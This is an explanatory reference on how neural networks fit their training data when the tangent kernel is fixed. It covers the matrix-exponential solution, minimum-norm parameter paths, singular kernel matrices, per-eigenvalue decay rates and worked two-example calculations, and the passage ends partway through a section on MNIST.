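# How a Network Fits Its Training Data When the Tangent Kernel Is Fixed: The Exact Solution and the Role of the Kernel Matrix

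## From training a network to an equation for its outputs

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a score, using adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters until the outputs on a set of examples come close to known target values. The standard method, gradient descent, repeatedly moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the total error. A network may have millions of parameters or far more, and the error depends on them in a complicated way, so tracking them individually rarely explains much. The outputs on the training examples, which in the simplest case are one number per example, are easier to track because a short equation describes how they change. The main quantity in this equation is the tangent kernel, a function of two inputs that measures how strongly training on one changes the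 output on the other. When the tangent kernel stays constant during training, the equation has an exact solution.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, named the kernel and proved that, for fully connected networks, it converges to a constant as the layers grow infinitely wide. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, arrived at the same matrix while studying why gradient descent can bring the training error of a two-layer network to zero even though the error surface is not convex. They found the predictions much easier to analyze than the weights. Their result holds for all training time at large but finite width, whereas Jacot and colleagues' result holds in the infinite-width limit over a finite stretch of training. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely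 Wide Neural Net*, credit Jacot and colleagues with isolating a notion that was already implicit in several convergence proofs of the period. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, showed that a sufficiently wide network trains almost exactly like a model that is linear in the network's parameters.

### The set-up

Write f(x; θ) for the model's output on input x when its parameters are θ, a list of p numbers. For now the output is a single number. The training set has n inputs x_1, ..., x_n with targets y_1, ..., y_n. Stack the n outputs at time t into a vector u(t) and the targets into a vector y. The residual r(t) = u(t) - y is then the list of current errors, and the squared loss is

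L(θ) = ½‖r‖² = ½ Σ_i (f(x_i; θ) - y_i)².

One step of gradient descent replaces θ by θ - η∇L(θ), where ∇L is the vector of the p partial derivatives of the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Divide the change in θ by η, let η shrink to zero, and the sequence of steps becomes a smooth path:

dθ/dt = -∇L(θ).

This is gradient flow. Time t is the accumulated learning rate, so a thousand steps at η = 0.01 correspond roughly to t = 10. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) treat the flow as an approximation, for small enough steps, to both gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from random samples of the data.

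Multiplying a vector by a matrix K usually changes the vector's direction. An eigenvector of K is a nonzero vector v that K only scales by a number λ, called its eigenvalue, so Kv = λv. A symmetric n-by-n matrix has n eigenvectors of length one at right angles to each other, so any vector of n errors is a sum of multiples of them. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has the eigenvector (1, 1)/√2 with eigenvalue 3 and the eigenvector (1, -1)/√2 with eigenvalue 1. If the two coordinates are errors on two training examples, (1, 1)/√2 means that both outputs are too high by the same amount, and (1, -1)/√2 means that the first is too high and the second is too low by the same amount. A symmetric matrix K is positive semidefinite if vᵀKv is nonnegative for every vector v, or equivalently if K has no negative eigenvalues.

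### From parameters to outputs in three steps

Let J be the n-by-p matrix whose row i is the gradient of the output f(x_i; θ) with respect to the parameters. Its entries measure how each output responds to a small change in each parameter.

Start with the motion of the parameters. Differentiating the squared loss brings down each error r_i times the gradient of the matching output, and adding these up gives ∇L = Jᵀr. Gradient flow therefore reads

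dθ/dt = -Jᵀ r.

Next, apply the chain rule to the outputs. They depend on time only through the parameters, so

du/dt = J dθ/dt.

Now substitute the parameter equation into this one. The targets do not move, so the residual changes exactly as fast as the outputs do, and

dr/dt = -J Jᵀ r = -K(t) r, with K = J Jᵀ.

The n-by-n matrix K is the kernel matrix. Its entry K_ij is the dot product of the gradients of f(x_i; θ) and f(x_j; θ), which is the tangent kernel evaluated at x_i and x_j. Some papers, including the one by Du and colleagues, call K a Gram matrix. Arora and colleagues state the equation as a lemma that follows from simple differentiation.

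K is positive semidefinite because vᵀKv = vᵀJJᵀv = ‖Jᵀv‖² ≥ 0 for any vector v. Under gradient flow, the loss changes at the rate -rᵀKr, so it never rises. An individual error may still grow for a while, as a small example shows.

### What an entry of the kernel matrix means

If only example j has an error, one small gradient step moves the parameters by -η r_j times the gradient of f(x_j; θ). To first order, this changes the output on example i by -η r_j K_ij, so K_ij measures how strongly a correction on example j affects the output on example i. The two outputs move in the same direction if K_ij is positive and in opposite directions if it is negative, and the output on example i does not change if K_ij is zero. The diagonal entry K_jj measures how strongly the output on example j responds to its own error.

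Take the linear model f(x; θ) = θ · x with three parameters, all starting at zero, and the training inputs (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The gradient of the output is the input itself, so K holds the dot products of the inputs and is the matrix from above with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Let the targets be 1 and 0. Both outputs start at 0, so the second is already correct and the residual is (-1, 0). The equation gives du/dt = (2, 1). The first output rises toward its target at speed 2, but the second also rises, at speed 1, because both outputs depend on the second parameter. Later training has to bring the second output back to 0.

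The entries have a similar reading in a real network. Du and colleagues study a network with one hidden layer of m units, each of which outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input through unchanged otherwise (the rectified linear unit, or ReLU). They fix the output weights at +1 or -1, divide the output by √m and train only the first layer. K_ij is then the dot product of the two inputs multiplied by the fraction of hidden units that are active on both. Inputs at right angles to each other do not interact at all. For two inputs of length one at an angle of 60 degrees, a wide layer with random weights has about a third of its units active on both, which makes K_ij about 1/6. The diagonal entries are about 1/2, so a correction on one input moves the other output a third as far. (The ReLU has no derivative at exactly zero. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the flow is strictly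 a differential inclusion, a generalization of a differential equation that allows more than one velocity at such points.)

The derivation does not require x_i to be in the training set, so the output f(x; θ) at any input x changes at the rate -Σ_j K(x, x_j) r_j, where K(x, x_j) is the tangent kernel between x and training input x_j. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Halverson, 2026) describes the kernel as non-local because it carries information about the loss from the training points to other points.

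### When the equation becomes linear with constant coefficients

The equation dr/dt = -K(t) r holds exactly at every moment of gradient flow on squared error, for any model whose output is differentiable in its parameters, regardless of depth or width. For most models, however, it cannot be solved in this form, because J depends on θ, and θ changes during training. Finding K at a later time requires knowing the parameters at that time, and so following the training up to that point. The eigenvectors of K can also change direction during training, so a pattern of errors that shrinks independently at one moment can mix with others at the next. Halverson adds that an ordinary network's kernel is also random, because it depends on the random initial parameters.

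A simple example of a kernel that changes during training is the network f(x; a, b) = abx, with one training example whose input is 1 and target is 2. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights is (b, a), so K is the single number a² + b². If a = b = 1 at the start, the output is 1 and K is 2. Gradient flow keeps the weights equal as both approach √2, where the output is 2 and K is 4. The error r obeys dr/dt = -K(t) r throughout, so its rate of decay relative to its size doubles over the course of training.

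If K stays constant, the equation is linear with constant coefficients, and its solution is a matrix exponential. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) show in *On the linearity of large non-linear models* that the tangent kernel is constant if and only if the model is linear in its parameters, meaning that f(x; θ) = θ · φ(x) + f_0(x) for some fixed functions φ and f_0. The kernel of such a model is clearly constant, because the gradient is φ(x), which does not contain θ. The converse is less obvious, since constant dot products between gradients seem to be a weaker condition than constant gradients. The model can still be nonlinear in its input, as in θ_1 x + θ_2 x² + θ_3 sin x. Liu and colleagues also stress that the tangent kernel is a property of the model alone. The loss and optimizer determine what multiplies K in the equation for the outputs, and for squared loss under gradient flow that factor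 is the residual.

Any differentiable model has a companion with an exactly constant kernel. Replace the model by its first-order expansion around the initial parameters θ_0:

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ_0) + ∇f(x; θ_0) · (θ - θ_0).

This is the linearized model, and its kernel matrix is always K(0), the original model's kernel matrix at the start of training. In the two-weight example, its output at input 1 is a + b - 1, and K = 2 throughout training. It reaches the target of 2 at a = b = 1.5, where the original model would output 2.25, which is too high. Chizat and colleagues point out that the original and linearized models always follow nearby paths early in training. They reserve the term "lazy training" for the less expected case in which the paths stay close until training stops. The parameters then move so little that the kernel hardly changes.

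Very wide networks are the main case in which a model that is nonlinear in its parameters has a nearly constant kernel. Lee and colleagues call the kernel computed from one actual network the empirical kernel. Jacot and colleagues proved that, as the hidden layers widen, this kernel approaches a limit that does not depend on the random draw of the initial weights and does not change during training. The network can still learn when each weight barely moves because it has so many weights. In a one-hidden-layer network of width m, scaled as these papers scale it, each weight moves by roughly 1/√m and changes the output by roughly 1/√m per unit of movement. The m contributions, each of size about 1/m, can add up to a change in the output that does not shrink with width. Liu and colleagues note that the largest change in any single weight vanishes as the network widens, but the Euclidean length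 of the vector of all the weight changes does not.

Making a network wide does not guarantee a constant kernel. Liu and colleagues show that the kernel fails to become constant if the network applies a nonlinear function to its final output, and generally also if it has a narrow layer in the middle. A constant kernel is also not obviously desirable. In the fixed-kernel limit, the hidden layers keep essentially the representations they started with, and a theorem about this regime may explain convergence without explaining feature learning, as Zhao notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026).

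### Conventions for the loss, time and several outputs

Eigenvalues of K will serve as rates of learning, so their scale has to be clear. This reference sums the loss over examples, as Du, Arora, Lee and their colleagues do. Jacot and colleagues, Halverson, and *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) average it instead, which divides the gradient by n and gives dr/dt = -(1/n) K r. The 2026 paper's bound on the training error therefore decays at the rate λ_0/n, where λ_0 is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. Multiplying an eigenvalue by n converts it from the averaged to the summed convention. Jacot and colleagues report a largest eigenvalue of 0.0457 for 512 handwritten digits, which corresponds to about 23.4 here. The outputs follow the same path under both conventions, but at different speeds. Leaving out the factor ½ in the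 loss likewise doubles every rate.

Lee and colleagues keep the learning rate in the equation, as dr/dt = -ηK r. We absorb η into t and write it explicitly only when the steps are discrete.

How a paper parameterizes its network also affects the size of K. Jacot and colleagues draw weights of order one and divide each layer's sum by the square root of the previous layer's width, which is now called the NTK parameterization. An ordinary network has this small factor in its initial weights instead. Lee and colleagues note that the two versions train identically if each layer's learning rate is rescaled by a width-dependent factor. Without that rescaling their kernels differ, so raw eigenvalues from two papers are comparable only if the papers use the same parameterization.

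A network that sorts images into classes usually has one output per class. With k outputs per example, the residual has nk entries and K is an nk-by-nk matrix, whose entries also describe how correcting one output on one example changes a different output on another. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and 50,000 training images, K has 500,000 rows. In the wide limit, the kernel that Jacot and colleagues derive has no coupling between different outputs and is the same for each of them. K therefore splits into k identical n-by-n blocks, and every eigenvalue of a block appears k times in the full matrix. The network then behaves like k single-output networks trained separately, so one n-by-n matrix is enough to describe them all.

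## The exact solution on the training points

With a single training example and a constant kernel, the equation dr/dt = -Kr means that the error r shrinks at a rate proportional to its size, so r(t) = e^(-Kt) r(0). With n examples, K is a matrix, and each error can affect how the others change. The solution has the same form, but e^(-Kt) is now a matrix exponential.

### The matrix exponential

The exponential of a number a is the sum of the series 1 + a + a²/2! + a³/3! + ..., and the same series defines the exponential of a square matrix A:

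exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + ...

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The series converges for every square matrix because the factorials eventually grow faster than the powers. exp(A) is the same size as A, but its entries are generally not the exponentials of A's entries. If A is diagonal, exp(A) is also diagonal, and each diagonal entry is the exponential of the matching entry of A.

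Now put A = -Kt and differentiate with respect to t, one term at a time. The derivative of (-t)^m K^m / m! is -K times the preceding term of the series. Adding up all the terms gives

d/dt exp(-Kt) = -K exp(-Kt).

At t = 0 every term except I vanishes. It follows that

r(t) = exp(-Kt) r(0)

starts at the right place and satisfies dr/dt = -Kr. The outputs are u = y + r, so

u(t) = (I - exp(-Kt)) y + exp(-Kt) u(0).

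The outputs at time t are a weighted sum of the targets and the initial outputs, with weights that add up to the identity matrix I. Because the weights are matrices, an individual output can move outside the interval between its initial value and its target.

The two-example model from the previous section shows this. Its kernel matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), its targets are 1 and 0, and both outputs start at 0. Write K = 3P + Q, where P has all entries ½ and Q has rows (½, -½) and (-½, ½). Then P² = P, Q² = Q, PQ = 0 and P + Q = I, so K^m = 3^m P + Q for every power m, and the series adds up to exp(-Kt) = e^(-3t) P + e^(-t) Q. Applying this to r(0) = (-1, 0) gives

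u_1(t) = 1 - ½(e^(-t) + e^(-3t)) and u_2(t) = ½(e^(-t) - e^(-3t)).

The second output starts at its target of 0, rises to about 0.19 at t ≈ 0.55, and then falls back toward 0. The first output is about 0.62 when the second peaks.

The equation has only one solution from this starting point. If s(t) is any solution with s(0) = r(0), then by the product rule the derivative of exp(Kt) s(t) is exp(Kt) K s - exp(Kt) K s = 0, because K commutes with its own exponential. So exp(Kt) s(t) is constant and equal to its initial value r(0), and multiplying by exp(-Kt), the inverse of exp(Kt), gives s(t) = exp(-Kt) r(0).

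This solution relies on K being constant. If K changes during training, replacing Kt with the integral of K(s) from 0 to t works when K is a single number, as in the two-weight network abx. It generally fails for matrices, because the derivative of the exponential has the required form only if K(t) commutes with that integral, and kernel matrices from different moments of training usually do not commute.

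The solution is much older than the tangent kernel. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, call it well known for linear regression and prove it by differentiation, as above. Zhao first derives it for ordinary least squares, then replaces the data matrix with the network's initial matrix of gradients. Jacot and colleagues write it for whole functions, as f_t = f* + exp(-tΠ)(f_0 - f*), where f* is the target function and Π is an operator that acts on the training outputs as K/n. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (2026) contains a version for a model with many outputs and an arbitrary starting point, and describes the flow as a standard semigroup evolution. This means that training for time s and then for time t gives the same result as training for time s + t, so the formula applies from any intermediate state.

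### The path of the parameters

The linearized model has a constant gradient matrix J, so the residual determines the parameters as well. Gradient flow moves them at the velocity dθ/dt = -Jᵀ r(t), and integrating from 0 to t gives

θ(t) - θ(0) = -Jᵀ M(t) r(0), where M(t) = ∫₀ᵗ exp(-Ks) ds.

If K has an inverse, M(t) = K⁻¹(I - exp(-Kt)), since this expression is zero at t = 0 and its derivative is exp(-Kt). The path is then

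θ(t) - θ(0) = -Jᵀ K⁻¹ (I - exp(-Kt)) r(0),

which is the form that Lee and colleagues give. Multiplying both sides by J recovers the change in the outputs, because JJᵀK⁻¹ = I.

Ali and colleagues, who start from zero parameters, write the same path with the p-by-p matrix JᵀJ inside the exponential. The two versions agree because Jᵀ(JJᵀ)^m = (JᵀJ)^m Jᵀ for every power m. A network usually has far more parameters than training examples, so the n-by-n matrix JJᵀ is much smaller.

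As t grows, exp(-Kt) vanishes if K is invertible, and the total parameter change approaches

Δ* = -Jᵀ K⁻¹ r(0).

When p is larger than n, infinitely many parameter changes fit the data. Gradient flow ends at the shortest one. To see why, note that a change Δ fits the data exactly when JΔ = -r(0). Any other fitting change therefore has the form Δ* + z with Jz = 0. The dot product of Δ* and z is -(K⁻¹r(0)) · (Jz) = 0, so the two are at right angles, and by Pythagoras ‖Δ* + z‖² = ‖Δ*‖² + ‖z‖². Adding z can only make the change longer. The squared length of the shortest change is

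‖Δ*‖² = r(0)ᵀ K⁻¹ JJᵀ K⁻¹ r(0) = r(0)ᵀ K⁻¹ r(0).

In the two-example model, Δ* = (2/3, 1/3, -1/3), with squared length 2/3. The parameters (1, 0, 0) also produce the outputs 1 and 0 with only one nonzero weight, but their squared length is 1. Gradient flow does not reach this sparser fit because its velocity is always a combination of the training gradients (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The difference between the two fits, (1/3, -1/3, 1/3), is at right angles to both gradients. Moving the parameters in that direction changes neither output, so gradient flow never does so to reduce the error.

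*Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) treats this description of the endpoint as an elementary fact and states it for a weighted distance from the initial parameters. Such weights arise, for example, when parameters have different learning rates. Zhao connects the unweighted version to ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared length of the parameters to the loss. For a linear model that starts at zero, the ridge solution approaches the same endpoint when the penalty shrinks to zero. Gradient flow thus keeps parameter changes small even though the loss has no term that penalizes large ones.

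Linearized gradient flow can take different paths under different losses and still reach the same parameters. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019) prove this in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks* for a broad class of losses whose gradient with respect to the outputs vanishes only at a perfect fit. The parameter velocity under any such loss is still Jᵀ times some vector, so the argument about right angles still applies. They exclude cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, because it has no minimum at finite parameter values.

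### How far the parameters have to move

The length of Δ* matters for real networks because the linearized model is a good approximation only near the initial parameters. Its square, r(0)ᵀK⁻¹r(0), depends on the targets as well as on the kernel, sometimes strongly. For example, the linear model θ · x with two parameters starting at zero and the nearly identical inputs (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) has a kernel matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.01). If both targets are 1, the parameters (1, 0) fit them, and the squared length is 1. If the targets are 1 and 0, the only fit is (1, -10), with squared length 101. The outputs must then differ by 1 while the inputs differ by only 0.1 in the second coordinate, so that coordinate needs a large weight.

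For any targets, ‖Δ*‖ is at most ‖r(0)‖/σ_min, where σ_min is the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of K. A theorem in *Deep learning: a statistical viewpoint* (2021) gives twice that bound, 2‖r(0)‖/σ_min, for the movement of the original, nonlinear model. The theorem requires the gradients' rate of change as the parameters move, multiplied by ‖r(0)‖, to be less than a quarter of the smallest eigenvalue of K. A linear model always meets this condition because its gradients never change. For the near-duplicate inputs with targets 1 and 0, the theorem's bound is about 28, while the parameters actually move by about 10. With both targets equal to 1, the bound rises to about 40 and the actual movement falls to 1. The bound depends on the size of the initial residual but not its direction, so it can be very loose when the residual lies mostly along eigenvectors of K with large eigenvalues.

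### When the kernel matrix is singular

If the second input moves to (1, 0), it coincides with the first and every entry of K is 1. K then sends the nonzero vector (1, -1) to zero, so it is singular, meaning it has no inverse. The vectors that K sends to zero form its null space. Because vᵀKv = ‖Jᵀv‖², a vector v is in the null space exactly when Jᵀv = 0, that is, when the training gradients, weighted by the entries of v, sum to zero. A nonzero v with this property exists whenever two training inputs are identical or the model has fewer parameters than training examples.

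The solution r(t) = exp(-Kt) r(0) remains valid when K is singular, because it contains no inverse. The integral form of the parameter path, -Jᵀ M(t) r(0), also remains valid, because M(t) = ∫₀ᵗ exp(-Ks) ds exists for every K. If v is in the null space of K, then exp(-Ks)v = v at every time s, so M(t)v = tv, which grows without limit. This growth does not affect the parameters, because Jᵀv = 0.

The part of the residual in the null space never moves. If Kv = 0, then

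d/dt (v · r) = -vᵀKr = -(Kv)ᵀr = 0,

where the second equality uses the symmetry of K. Split the initial residual into a null-space part r_0 and a part r_+ at right angles to the null space. Training shrinks r_+ to zero and leaves r_0 exactly as it was, so the loss approaches ½‖r_0‖². No parameter setting of the linearized model has a lower loss. A parameter change Δ changes the outputs by JΔ, and v · (JΔ) = (Jᵀv) · Δ = 0 for every v in the null space, so no Δ can alter r_0. The remaining error comes from the model, and longer training or a better optimizer would not remove it.

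Suppose the duplicate examples have targets 1 and 0 and both outputs start at 0. The initial residual (-1, 0) splits into r_+ = (-½, -½) and r_0 = (-½, ½). The nonzero eigenvalue of K is 2, so

r(t) = e^(-2t)(-½, -½) + (-½, ½).

Both outputs approach ½, the average of the conflicting targets, and the loss approaches ¼. If both targets are 1, the initial residual (-1, -1) has no component in the null space of K, so the model fits both examples exactly even though K is singular.

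Zhao notes that a linearized network with a singular kernel matrix K cannot fit arbitrary labels. Fitting arbitrary labels requires K to be positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are positive. As this example shows, a network with a singular K can still fit some labels, exactly when u(0) - y has no component in the null space of K.

Ali and colleagues cover both cases with one formula by using the Moore–Penrose inverse K⁺, which inverts K on the directions orthogonal to its null space and sends the null space to zero. Replacing K⁻¹ by K⁺ in the parameter path gives the same result as the integral, because the two differ only on the null space of K, which Jᵀ sends to zero. The final parameter change is then -Jᵀ K⁺ r(0), which is the shortest change that reaches the lowest possible loss.

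### Using the formula in place of training

Lee and colleagues point out that the kernel matrix and the initial outputs are enough to calculate the linearized network's whole course of training without running gradient descent. To do this, compute u(0) and K once and then diagonalize K, which means finding its eigenvectors and eigenvalues. With the eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix V and the eigenvalues on the diagonal of a matrix Λ, K = VΛVᵀ. Since VᵀV = I, every power of K is K^m = VΛ^mVᵀ, and the exponential becomes

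exp(-Kt) = V exp(-Λt) Vᵀ.

The outputs at time t are therefore u(t) = y + V exp(-Λt) Vᵀ r(0). Once Vᵀr(0) is calculated, each value of t takes n scalar exponentials and one multiplication by V, or about n² operations, however large t is. K does not depend on the targets, so the same diagonalization works for any other targets on the same inputs.

Summing the defining series directly is a poor alternative, even for a single number. The terms of the series for e^(-20) grow to about 43 million, then cancel to give about 0.000000002. In standard double-precision arithmetic, the rounding error in the largest terms is as big as the answer.

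*Neural Tangents* (2019) describes a Python library that does this calculation. The function *neural_tangents.predict.gradient_descent_mse* takes a kernel matrix and the targets and returns the predictions at any time during continuous-time training on squared error. Its time argument counts training steps, so it has to be multiplied by the learning rate to give the t used here. The developers warn in the source code that the first call is slow and uses a lot of memory because it diagonalizes the kernel matrix.

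According to *Neural Tangent Kernel: A Survey* (Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov, 2022), computing K directly takes on the order of pn² operations, storing it takes n² numbers, and inverting it takes another n³ operations. Diagonalization is also of order n³. If p exceeds n, computing K can be the step that requires the most computation. With 10,000 examples and a million parameters, it takes about 10¹⁴ multiplications, compared with an n³ of 10¹². The pn² estimate does not apply to the infinite-width kernel of a fully connected network, which Jacot and colleagues calculate layer by layer without any actual parameters.

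Golikov and colleagues consider the direct approach feasible up to about 10,000 training points and infeasible from about 100,000. At 8 bytes per entry, K takes up 0.8 gigabytes for 10,000 points and 80 gigabytes for 100,000. A large machine can store the larger matrix, so the exact limit depends on the hardware, but each tenfold increase in n multiplies the memory by 100 and the diagonalization time by about 1,000. A million examples would need 8 terabytes for K alone. At finite width, the full kernel matrix has a row for each output of each example, so for CIFAR-10 it has 500,000 rows and needs 2 terabytes. The infinite-width kernel needs only one block of 50,000 rows, which takes up 20 gigabytes.

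### Two misprints in the original papers

Two of the main papers on this solution contain a slip in a formula that readers may want to copy. Jacot and colleagues give the matrix-exponential solution correctly but then expand it along the eigenspaces of Π. They decompose the difference f* - f_0 into pieces Δ⁰, Δ¹, Δ² and so on, with Δ⁰ in the null space, and write the trajectory as

f_t = f* + Δ⁰ + Σ_i e^(-tλ_i) Δ^i.

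At t = 0 the pieces Δ^i add up to f* - f_0, so the right side of the expansion is 2f* - f_0 rather than f_0. For a network that starts at 0 with a target of 1, the expansion gives an initial output of 2. The expansion is correct if the pieces decompose f_0 - f* instead, which is consistent with the paper's expression for the endpoint, f_0 - Σ_i Δ^i.

One step of discrete gradient descent changes the residual from r to r - ηKr = (I - ηK)r, so i steps multiply it by (I - ηK)^i. This power should replace the exponential e^(-ηKt) in the continuous-time solution. Lee and colleagues mistakenly give the replacement as 1 - (1 - ηK)^i, in this report's notation for the kernel. That expression is zero at i = 0, so the formula would put the outputs on their targets before any training. With a small enough learning rate and a positive definite K, it would then move them back toward their initial values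 as training went on. The printed expression is the correct replacement for I - e^(-ηKt), which also appears in their formulas.

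## Each eigen-direction is fitted at its own rate

The factorization K = VΛVᵀ also describes how training proceeds. Each column v_i of V is a pattern of errors across the training points. If the kernel is constant, the error's component along each pattern shrinks exponentially at a rate equal to that pattern's eigenvalue, independently of the others.

### From n coupled errors to n separate ones

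The amount of pattern v_i in the residual is the dot product v_iᵀ r(t). Because K is symmetric, v_iᵀK = λ_i v_iᵀ, and so

d/dt (v_iᵀ r) = -v_iᵀ K r = -λ_i (v_iᵀ r).

This equation contains no other component of the residual. It has the same form as the equation for a single training example, and its solution is

v_iᵀ r(t) = exp(-λ_i t) v_iᵀ r(0).

Zhao reaches the same result by rewriting the whole residual in the coordinates Vᵀr, where the kernel matrix becomes diagonal. The eigenvectors have length one and stand at right angles to each other, so the squared length of r is the sum of its squared components. The loss is therefore

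L(t) = ½ Σ_i exp(-2λ_i t) (v_iᵀ r(0))².

The eigenvalues and the initial components v_iᵀ r(0) determine this curve. The eigenvalues depend only on the model and the training inputs, while the initial components also depend on the targets and the initial outputs.

The decoupling explains why the second output in the two-example model starts at its target, moves away, and then returns. Its error is the sum of -½e^(-3t), from the pattern (1, 1)/√2, and ½e^(-t), from the pattern (1, -1)/√2. These terms cancel at t = 0, but the negative one decays three times as fast, so the error becomes positive before it shrinks back toward zero. The error on a single example can therefore grow for a time, even though no component along an eigenvector grows in size.

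A component halves every ln(2)/λ_i ≈ 0.69/λ_i units of time. It reaches 1% of its initial size at

t = ln(100)/λ_i ≈ 4.6/λ_i,

and every further factor of ten takes another 2.3/λ_i. Its contribution to the loss is proportional to its square, so that contribution halves in half the time and is down to 0.01% when the component itself is at 1%. The slowest direction takes κ times as long as the fastest to shrink by any given factor, where κ is the condition number, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. According to *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026), this ratio is typically enormous in practice even if one leaves out the zero eigenvalues, and it produces a sharp split between fast and slow directions.

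If two eigenvalues are equal, their eigenvectors are not unique. Any two perpendicular unit vectors in the plane they span can serve as the eigenvectors, and every error pattern in that plane shrinks at the same rate. A zero eigenvalue gives an infinite half-life, which matches the earlier result that the part of the residual in the null space never changes.

If the kernel changes and v_i rotates during training, the derivative of v_iᵀ r gains the term (dv_i/dt)ᵀ r, which accounts for the mixing of patterns mentioned in the first section.

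### The loss curve can only flatten

Each component decays at a constant relative rate, but their sum does not. Let p_i(t) be the share of the loss that lies along v_i at time t:

p_i(t) = (v_iᵀ r(t))² / ‖r(t)‖².

These shares are nonnegative and add up to one. Differentiating the formula for L(t) and dividing by L(t) gives the relative rate of decrease,

-(1/L) dL/dt = 2 Σ_i p_i λ_i = 2λ̄,

where λ̄ is the mean of the eigenvalues weighted by the shares. The eigenvalues are fixed, so the rate can change only because the shares do. To see how they change, take the logarithm of p_i and differentiate. The numerator contributes -2λ_i and the denominator contributes 2λ̄, so

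dp_i/dt = -2p_i(λ_i - λ̄).

Directions with above-average eigenvalues lose share and the others gain it. The mean then changes at the rate

dλ̄/dt = Σ_i λ_i dp_i/dt = -2 Σ_i p_i λ_i (λ_i - λ̄) = -2 Σ_i p_i (λ_i - λ̄)².

The last step subtracts λ̄ Σ_i p_i(λ_i - λ̄), which is zero, from the sum. The final expression is -2 times the weighted variance of the eigenvalues. A variance is never negative, so λ̄ never rises. It stays constant only if all the remaining error lies in directions that share one eigenvalue. Otherwise it falls toward the smallest eigenvalue whose direction has a nonzero initial component.

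On a logarithmic scale, the loss curve therefore becomes less steep or stays straight as training goes on. In the two-example model, the directions with eigenvalues 3 and 1 each account for half of the initial loss. The relative rate of decrease starts at 4, falls to about 2.5 by t = 0.5 and about 2.07 by t = 1, and approaches 2, twice the smaller eigenvalue.

Since the rate starts at 2λ̄(0) and never falls below 2λ_min, the loss lies between two exponentials:

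L(0) exp(-2λ̄(0)t) ≤ L(t) ≤ L(0) exp(-2λ_min t).

The upper bound holds for any targets, but the lower bound depends on them through λ̄(0) = r(0)ᵀKr(0)/‖r(0)‖², which can be computed with one matrix-vector product and without diagonalizing K. An early measurement of the loss curve is a poor guide to when training will finish, because the directions that account for most of the loss at the end may account for a negligible share of it at the beginning.

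This result can also reveal that a kernel is not constant. In the two-weight network abx from the first section, the relative rate of the loss rises from 4 to 8 during training. No constant kernel can produce this rise under gradient flow on squared error, so the network's kernel must change. A flattening loss does not show that the kernel is constant, because the loss can also flatten when the kernel changes.

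*Learning Rate Annealing Can Provably Help Generalization, Even for Convex Problems* (2020) uses these different rates in a proof. By the time gradient flow has reduced the training loss to a small set value, the error along the fast directions has almost vanished, and most of the remaining error lies along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues.

### Two inputs at an angle

The effect of the inputs on the eigenvalues is easy to see with two training points. Take the wide one-hidden-layer ReLU network that Du and colleagues study, with only the first layer trained. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, a different paper from their work on exact computation, use the closed form of its limiting kernel. For inputs of length one at an angle of θ radians, it is

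K_ij = x_i·x_j (π - θ)/(2π).

Here (π - θ)/(2π) is the share of hidden units active on both inputs. The kernel matrix for two inputs has ½ on the diagonal and b = cos θ · (π - θ)/(2π) off the diagonal. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue ½ + b, and (1, -1)/√2, with eigenvalue ½ - b.

Suppose both outputs start at 0. The residual then lies entirely along the first eigenvector if the labels are equal, such as 1 and 1, and along the second if they are opposite, such as 1 and -1. In either case, the error decays as a single exponential.

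| Angle between inputs | Eigenvalue, equal labels | Eigenvalue, opposite labels | Time to 1% error, equal | Time to 1% error, opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120° | 0.417 | 0.583 | 11.1 | 7.9 |
| 90° | 0.500 | 0.500 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 60° | 0.667 | 0.333 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| 10° | 0.965 | 0.035 | 4.8 | 132 |
| 1° | 0.997 | 0.0029 | 4.6 | 1,614 |

At 60° the eigenvalues are 2/3 and 1/3, so opposite labels take twice as long to fit as equal ones. At 10° they take almost 28 times as long. Moving the inputs closer together barely speeds up the fitting of equal labels, because the two eigenvalues always add up to 1 and the larger one is already close to 1. The smaller one goes to zero as the angle does, so opposite labels take longer and longer to fit.

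Opposite labels are slow to fit here because the two inputs have nearly equal gradients, so most of what the network learns from one input moves the output on the other in the same direction. The correction that separates the outputs is the small difference between those gradients. At 120° the off-diagonal entry is negative, so raising one output lowers the other, and the network fits opposite labels faster than equal ones.

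Labels of 1 and 0 mix the two patterns equally. At 10°, the common part of the error has almost gone by t = 5, when the outputs are about 0.58 and 0.42. The loss has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.18, and its relative rate of decrease has dropped from 1 to about 0.07. The two outputs then take more than a hundred further units of time to separate. Exact duplicates with these labels would stop at ½ each. Near-duplicates also approach ½ at first and then move away from it slowly, so a loss curve that looks flat may still be falling toward zero.

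### A single direction in a real network

Jacot and colleagues tested the exponential decay of one eigen-direction on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They computed the leading eigenvectors of the kernel matrix for 512 digits, using a ReLU network of width 10,000, whose kernel approximates the infinite-width limit. For the averaged loss, the largest eigenvalue was the 0.0457 quoted in the first section, and the next two were 0.00108 and 0.00078.

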